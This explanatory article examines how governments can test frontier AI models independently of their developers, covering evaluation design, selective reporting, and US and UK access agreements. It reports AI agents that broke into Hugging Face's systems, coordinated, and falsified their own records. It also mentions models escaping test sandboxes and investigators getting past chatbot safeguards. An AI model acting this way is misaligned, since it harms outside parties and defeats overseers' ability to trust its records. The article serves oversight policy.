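# How governments can test frontier AI models independently of their developers

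## What does it mean for a government to test a frontier model independently?

A government tests an AI model independently when a public authority examines the model and reaches its own findings instead of relying on the developer, the company that built it. Governments are most concerned about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Officials want to know whether a frontier model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether people could lose control of it. Developers run many such tests themselves. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for governments to test as well: developers' own safety research follows no common standard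 of quality, and questions of national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

Four public bodies matter most in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release and researches their risks, but it is not a regulator and cannot decide whether a developer may release a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It now appears on NIST's website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities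 that may threaten national security. The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The European Commission created the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines.

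### The basic terms

Most users, and many testers, reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive the model's answers. The weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, stay with the developer. A tester using an API therefore cannot directly check which version of the model is answering or what filters operate between them, while the developer can record every question the tester sends. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter such an open-weight model without asking permission.

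An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Users encounter them as refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts. Capability and safeguards need separate tests because a model may be able to write an attack program and still refuse to. Testers want to measure capability on a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained or configured not to refuse, but they need to test safeguards on the version that customers will get.

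Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods. Testers reword the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on the kind of task being tested, find ways around its safeguards, or build software that gives it access to files and the internet. They need to do this because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that they failed to bring it out. A high score is stronger evidence of ability, unless the model had seen the answers or cheated. The institute acknowledged that its methods were still far from showing the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. It also thought the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

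### Five kinds of evidence

A government can learn about a frontier model in five ways, which differ in how much the developer controls. The least independent is a staged demonstration, in which company staff show officials the model doing something the staff have picked. The officials learn that the model can do that one thing at least once, but nothing about what the staff left out.

A developer's published results cover far more than a demonstration does, and the developer knows its model better than anyone else. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that in 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. Even when a published score is honest, readers may not be able to tell how hard the testers tried.

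A developer can also hire an outside firm to test its model. The firm's staff did not build the model and have a professional reputation to protect, but they still depend on the developer for access to it. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but the companies can limit the evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

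On the fourth rung, a government does the testing itself, with access that the developer grants. AISI and CAISI do most of their work on unreleased models this way. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers could not get. But developers do not have to grant this access. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework and expressly creates no licensing requirement. In Britain, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was "offering" companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation. The EU's AI Office, unlike AISI and CAISI, has the power to demand access.

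Governments get the most independent evidence by testing a model they obtained without the developer's help, which is easy when the model's weights are open. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The AI Security Institute found that the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about level with those of frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier.

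A government can also test a closed model by using it as a customer would. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This is good independent evidence that the safeguards could fail, but it doesn't reliably show which product was safest. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO accepted Anthropic's points that it had run too few trials to compare the four and that the tests captured a single point in time.

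The most independent tests are therefore not the best way to answer every question. GAO's investigators needed nobody's consent, but they had only a customer's access, and only after the products went on sale. CAISI can examine a model before release with the safeguards off, but only if the developer agrees. A government gets both independence and deep access with an open-weight model, but by then everyone else has the weights too, and the developer cannot take them back.

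### Six choices that decide how independent a test is

The label "government test" can cover very different arrangements, so it helps to look inside the test. Someone has to settle six things:

1. which version of the model to test;
2. which tasks to set;
3. which settings and tools the model gets;
4. how much time the testers have;
5. what the results mean;
6. what to publish.

A test is more independent when the developer has the final say over fewer of these six decisions. In a staged demonstration, the developer makes all six. With granted access, the government usually writes its own tasks and draws its own conclusions, while the developer decides which version of the model to hand over and when.

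A government can consult a model's developer and still test the model independently, as long as it is free to ignore the developer's advice. The AI Security Institute wanted regular technical discussions with company staff before and during testing, because those staff have the most experience of evaluating the model.

Suppose a government wants to know whether an unreleased model could break into a company's network with nobody guiding it, and has 50 "capture the flag" tasks, a common format for such tests. In each task, the testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a practice computer system. They then run the model as an agent, meaning that software lets it take a long series of actions on its own, and see whether it finds the flag. A computer can mark the result.

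If the developer supplies only the version it plans to sell, the model may refuse most of the tasks. The low score would then reflect the safeguards, and the government still wouldn't know what the model could do for someone who got around them. The institute asked for both the helpful-only version and the one meant for customers, so that it could measure capabilities and safeguards separately. The government also needs some assurance that the developer won't train the model further after the test and release something more capable.

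A developer that has seen the test tasks could train the model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score would then reflect memory as much as skill. If the developer chooses the tasks, it could choose areas where its model is weak. The institute found that performance varied greatly across areas of cyber work, so a poor result in one area was little evidence of how a model would do in the others. It is better for the government to write the tasks itself and keep them secret. If the government tests through an API, keeping them secret requires the developer to promise not to log them.

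Whoever chooses a test's settings and tools has a good deal of control over the result. If a model solves a task one time in five, a test that allows a single attempt will record a failure 80% of the time. If the test allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both tests are accurate, and which one better reflects the real danger depends on the attacker, who can often try again but may also set off an alarm by failing. Access to the internet or to ordinary hacking software can also shift the score.

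By the institute's early estimates, a quick round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. The most thorough tests, in which experts attack the model by hand and sometimes study human users, could take several weeks. The voluntary US framework provides for up to 30 days of access. A developer that hands over the model ten days before launch in effect limits the government to the quick round, even if the government wanted more thorough tests.

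The same test result can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose the model captures 30 of the 50 flags. The developer may point out that nobody was defending the practice networks, and an official may reply that the previous model captured only 12. Both would be right, and it is easier to keep the argument honest if most of it happens before the test. The institute wrote down its methods, scoring rules and report format before it received a model, and it hoped eventually to fix in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Evaluators also need to check how the model captured the flags. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can appear to have booked a flight correctly after making a huge mistake along the way, which only a record of all its steps would reveal. For covered frontier models in the United States, the NSA's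 director has the final say on the threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, noted that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

**The publication.** If the developer can block or edit the report, the public may never hear about the 30 flags. A government can also withhold them, and a test that is fully independent of the developer may still be subject to political pressure. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, though others thought the closer tie could bring the centre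 more prominence and money. On 24 November CAISI did publish draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). The guidance covers how to test, but doesn't report the results of CAISI's tests on particular models.

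## Why are demonstrations and tests chosen by the developer not enough?

A developer can tell officials nothing but the truth about its model and still leave them with a false picture of it. The argument for this has three premises, and it does not assume that anyone lies:

1. The developer chooses what to show: the version of the model, the tasks, and the runs that go into the presentation.
2. The developer stands to gain or lose by what the viewer concludes.
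3. The developer knows things that the viewer does not, above all the results it left out.
4. Therefore what the developer shows can be true and still mislead, and the viewer cannot tell from the material alone whether it does.

The argument needs all three premises. A company with nothing at stake would have no reason to prefer its good results to its bad ones. A company that had to name its tasks before anyone ran the model on them could not leave out the particular tasks the model failed, although it could still favour areas where it expected the model to do well. If the viewer picked the tasks, the developer's private knowledge would matter much less. Car and aircraft regulators met the same problem with Volkswagen and Boeing.

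A developer wants high scores when it is selling a model, but low scores when officials ask whether the model could help someone attack a power station. It can get a low score without cheating, simply by not trying very hard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a cyber security test called CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better software tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The low score need not have been deliberate, but an official who saw only that figure would have badly underestimated the model.

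### Fifty prompts and ten runs

Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 2% of prompts of a certain kind. If an official draws 50 of these prompts at random, the chance that the model passes them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the official has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if the developer chooses the prompts and has already run 10,000 of them, it can leave out the 200 or so that failed and pick 50 from the other 9,800, and the official will see no failures.

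A worse model that fails on 20% of the prompts would get through a random draw of 50 without failing only about once in 70,000 tries, so a random draw with no failures is very strong evidence that the official is not dealing with such a model. But the developer still has 8,000 successes to choose from. It can give a flawless demonstration with either model, so the demonstration doesn't help the official tell which one the company has built.

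Even if 50 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, the official can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate across the pool is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes about 150 prompts with no failures. The official can't calculate such a limit at all for prompts that somebody picked by hand. And if the developer supplies the 10,000 prompts from which the official draws, the developer still chooses what the model can be tested on.

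A developer can select favorable scores as well as favorable prompts. A model's score usually changes a little from run to run, because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3. A developer that runs the test once can expect a score of 50, but one that runs it ten times and publishes the best result can expect about 54.6, because the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 27 runs, the best score averages about 56. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer to publish the lowest score, which averages about 45.4 over ten runs.

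All of those scores are real, and they all come from the same model. A reader could correct for the selection if the developer said how many runs it had made. If it doesn't, someone else can run the test once more, and the expected score drops back to 50.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

There is good evidence from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, that AI developers select in this way. Users of this website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model and publishes a leaderboard that has greatly influenced the press and the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased variants, and that the public saw only the score of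 the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, the start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

To measure how much this practice helped, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice on a larger scale, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain. It reports about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

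Arena's *Our response* disputed the size of the effect. Arena said the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and it estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted. It said the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter several variants, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

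Arena is probably right that luck alone buys a developer only a few points once enough people have voted. But calling the difference noise doesn't answer the selection argument, because a developer who keeps the best of several scores is exploiting noise. New votes also correct only for luck. If a developer enters ten variants and one happens to suit Arena's voters, that variant will keep scoring well, whether or not it is better at anything else. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena had skipped over this point in its first reply, and that companies could try dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. The researchers also had a stake in the dispute, since most of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclosed.

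The model a developer enters on a leaderboard can differ from the one it releases, as happened with Llama 4. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's entry was a version customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

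Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy Arena (2026) updated on 30 April, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it enters before release is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ, or if the public cannot use the model within two weeks of the score appearing. Early scores count as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by strictly limiting private variants, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private variants and provides for sharing their results with the developer alone. A developer can therefore no longer easily swap the model after the test, but the public still does not learn how many variants the developer tried.

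### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

Even outside investigators can depend on the developer's choices. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only external investigation and notes that the breach had not triggered any mandatory report to the authorities.

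The terms of the investigation were narrow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, after an original offer of two days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the agents had hidden what they did or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were.

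The study covered events only up to 13 July, but the agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the later events probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The investigators also could not query the main model, an unreleased research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said that it had locked its own researchers out of the model too, which is a sensible precaution after a break-in. As a result, the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not run the model again to see what it would do in other circumstances.

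OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators took no payment, and they stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. That assurance is valuable, but they also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

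The best evidence about selection comes from the inquiry's timeline. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had gathered by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and reasoned. To check how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from those the agents had exchanged and tried to identify which agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a much larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

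OpenAI then handed over about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They were selected by a simple search that the investigators could inspect. With these, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages. The new material also changed their findings. They learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and they understood much better how the agents had organised themselves. Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI meant the first set to mislead anyone. Its staff had looked for transcripts about the break-in, and those left out most of what surrounded it. But without a random sample, the investigators would have had little idea how much was missing.

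They also didn't have time to read everything, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

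In November OpenAI agreed to longer assessments by the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

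These terms are better than the summer's, but OpenAI still controls much of what Apollo can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, and that it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Anthropic has promised its evaluators access comparable to an employee's. But the first of them, the consultancy Accenture, will have a commercial stake, because Anthropic will pay it and already runs a joint business group with it.

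### The case for relying on developers

An outside tester lacks the developer's training data, its records of earlier tests and the people who built the system. The three investigators had to question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth to understand the material. OpenAI's staff also improved on one of their checks, tracing six of the fifteen attack messages when the investigators had traced only three. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. A government that refused all such help to stay independent would often end up with a worse test.

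Companies have also published findings that damaged them. On the day the outside report came out, OpenAI released its own, which covered the full two months of the incident in less depth. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' real systems.

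Officials have good reason to believe admissions like these, because a company choosing results to make itself look good would leave them out. For the same reason, a company's silence is weak evidence that it has nothing to admit. Sometimes a company can't realistically keep quiet because others already know, as Hugging Face did after cutting off the intruders itself.

Economists have a more general argument for trusting disclosure, which works when customers know what a seller could have shown them and can check what it does show. If customers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, sellers with excellent results will publish them, those with fairly good results will follow to avoid looking bad, and eventually only the worst will stay silent. Car buyers can be suspicious of a missing fuel consumption figure because they know every petrol car has one, but readers of a leaderboard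 did not know that Meta had 26 other variants.

A developer bears much of the loss when its model does harm, since it may lose customers, face lawsuits and bring stricter regulation on itself. That gives it a strong reason to find out what is wrong with the model, but a weaker one to tell anybody. Others also bear some of the loss. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the break-in but still had to deal with the consequences. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore test less than the public would want.

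Companies also have legitimate reasons for limiting access. Goyal and colleagues mention trade secrets and personal data, and note that even ordinary customer access can let someone copy a model's abilities or extract material from its training data. But officials can check a developer's work without repeating all of it. If a company reports that its model failed on fewer than 2% of 10,000 prompts, officials could seriously test that claim with a much smaller random sample from a pool of prompts they have inspected.

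### What only a state can add

Some tests require information that no company has. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. They argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses for the model. That may be realistic against amateurs, but it is much harder against a hostile state with large resources. Outsiders cannot tell how good such a state is at this, because the relevant information is classified.

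Classified knowledge can change which question a tester asks. For example, a company testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon might write 100 questions based on the published literature and find that the model does badly on nearly all of them. But an intelligence service may know that a particular group already has most of the skills and has been stuck for years on one step. If the model can explain that step, it is dangerous to release, however poor its overall score. The officials cannot give the company the question, because it would reveal what they know about the group and its progress. They have to run the test themselves or arrange security clearances for some of the company's staff.

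The same knowledge helps in deciding where to set a threshold. A model that finds flaws in ordinary office software may add little to what a foreign intelligence service can already do, but a great deal to what a criminal gang can. A government with good intelligence on both can better judge the difference. That is one reason to involve an agency such as the NSA, which applies a classified threshold to covered frontier models.

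However, if a government announces that a model has passed a secret test, the public is in much the same position as an official watching a company's demonstration, because someone else chose the tasks, has a stake in the result and knows what the announcement left out. Good intelligence also does not remove the doubt about low scores. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a test can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

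## What access do governments get by voluntary agreement?

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain get unreleased models because developers agree to provide them, and neither agency can require developers to do so.

### The CAISI agreements

The American arrangement began on 29 August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a document that sets out what the parties intend to do and usually isn't legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also research ways to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

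The agreements came out of President Biden's AI policy, but the testing continued after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. CAISI later renegotiated the terms to fit the new administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. A spokesperson said that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

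The agreements let CAISI test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and use it for research. Testing after release is useful because developers keep changing their products and users find tricks that the testers missed. CAISI can also test versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, as NIST said in May. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part too. Many of them work with CAISI through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, so CAISI doesn't need its own specialist in every kind of weapon.

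CAISI can recommend changes to a model, but the company decides whether to make them. NIST's two notices mention no minimum period of access, no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for withholding one. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for the public to learn about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

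### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second route, run mainly by security agencies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to set it up. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, but NIST does not lead. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process works like this:

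1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model is "covered".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber security), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
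4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The wording of the third step is ambiguous. The order describes both the threshold and the designation of models, then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That could mean deciding where the threshold is or which models are over it. The director probably makes the final decision on both.

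The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could get it as early as 1 September, but the developer could also wait until 28 September and still meet the terms, leaving testers three days before the partners received it.

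Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold in the order. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not meet the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement with the developer.

To protect developers, the order requires suitable rules for government access, covering confidentiality, cyber security, intellectual property, nondisclosure, what officials may use the model for, and the risk that someone with authorised access steals or leaks it. These protections are hard to enforce because, under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

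Section 3 ends by ruling out its use as authority for any mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers untouched. Within about two weeks of signing the order, the government cited national security and told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic blocked everyone's access to ensure it complied, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials used export controls and then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. A developer can therefore decline a review under the order, but the government could still stop it from selling the model abroad.

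### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House has not published it, so outsiders know it mainly from what people at that meeting told reporters.

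By their account, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models, although the order itself does not. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

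Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government's findings are then more likely to apply to the product people get, but a serious problem found a few weeks before launch will be expensive for the company to fix.

A month later, people involved still didn't know how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or exactly which models were covered. One told Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026), that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they built one. Publishing the threshold would show attackers and rival states what American agencies consider dangerous, but keeping it secret makes it harder for a company to tell whether to come forward.

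Companies have taken part nonetheless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or even say that a review took place. So outsiders can't calculate what share of eligible models the government has seen.

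More voluntary measures followed in the autumn, but none gives officials a right to examine a model. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten recommended practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. One is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

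### AISI's agreements and the break in September 2026

Britain's arrangement is simpler, because AISI makes its own agreements with the developers. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, all "in voluntary collaboration" with leading developers. In a second answer with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he refused to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI their newest models before release, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Under that policy, the public would not normally find out if a company stopped sharing its models.

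For a long time the agreements seemed to work well. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In early September AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The company said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. It is unclear what changed. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations but had still let AISI test it, as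 Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, said that Anthropic had not given AISI an explanation.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some people in Britain already feared Washington would become the only place that reviewed frontier models. The American framework gave them little reassurance, because in August it had been unclear whether a foreign government could count as one of the order's "trusted partners", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

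On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official explained that the developers were American and that the administration handled every new frontier model this way (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

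The request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently exclude AISI. But if American agencies use all 30 days and the developer releases the model on the 31st, AISI can't test it before release. The official also said the purpose was to secure US systems before sharing the models, and fixing the flaws a model finds could take much longer than testing the model.

AISI could presumably have used Opus 5.5 after its launch like any other customer, but the safeguards would have hindered its testing, and it would have been too late to influence the release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the request as AISI's second setback in a month.

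The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos 5.1, which AISI was already without in early September.

Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Google was not among the two companies in the reported request, so his statement did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed. Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. AISI had tested the model underlying both before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug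 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The British government got its access back through diplomacy. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and the minister credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives talk. When reporters asked how long the access would last, Narayan was confident about access to the current generation of models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

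### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. The US institute signed its first two within a year of its founding, and CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations before the EU's AI Office could enforce its powers. A legislature may need years to agree on a testing law, and by the time the law takes effect, it may describe models that nobody builds any more. CAISI could also renegotiate its agreements without asking Congress when the administration's priorities changed.

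Supporters also expect companies to be more candid when they have chosen to cooperate. A company under legal compulsion may give officials only what the law requires, whereas a willing one can lend them its engineers and point out where the model behaves strangely. Testers especially need this help when working out how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. Companies have given testers versions with reduced safeguards, which is good evidence that the cooperation goes beyond a sales demonstration.

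There is much less evidence that a legal duty would make companies more guarded. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August, so there is little to compare. Governments can also combine the two approaches, since a company that must provide its model may still choose to explain it.

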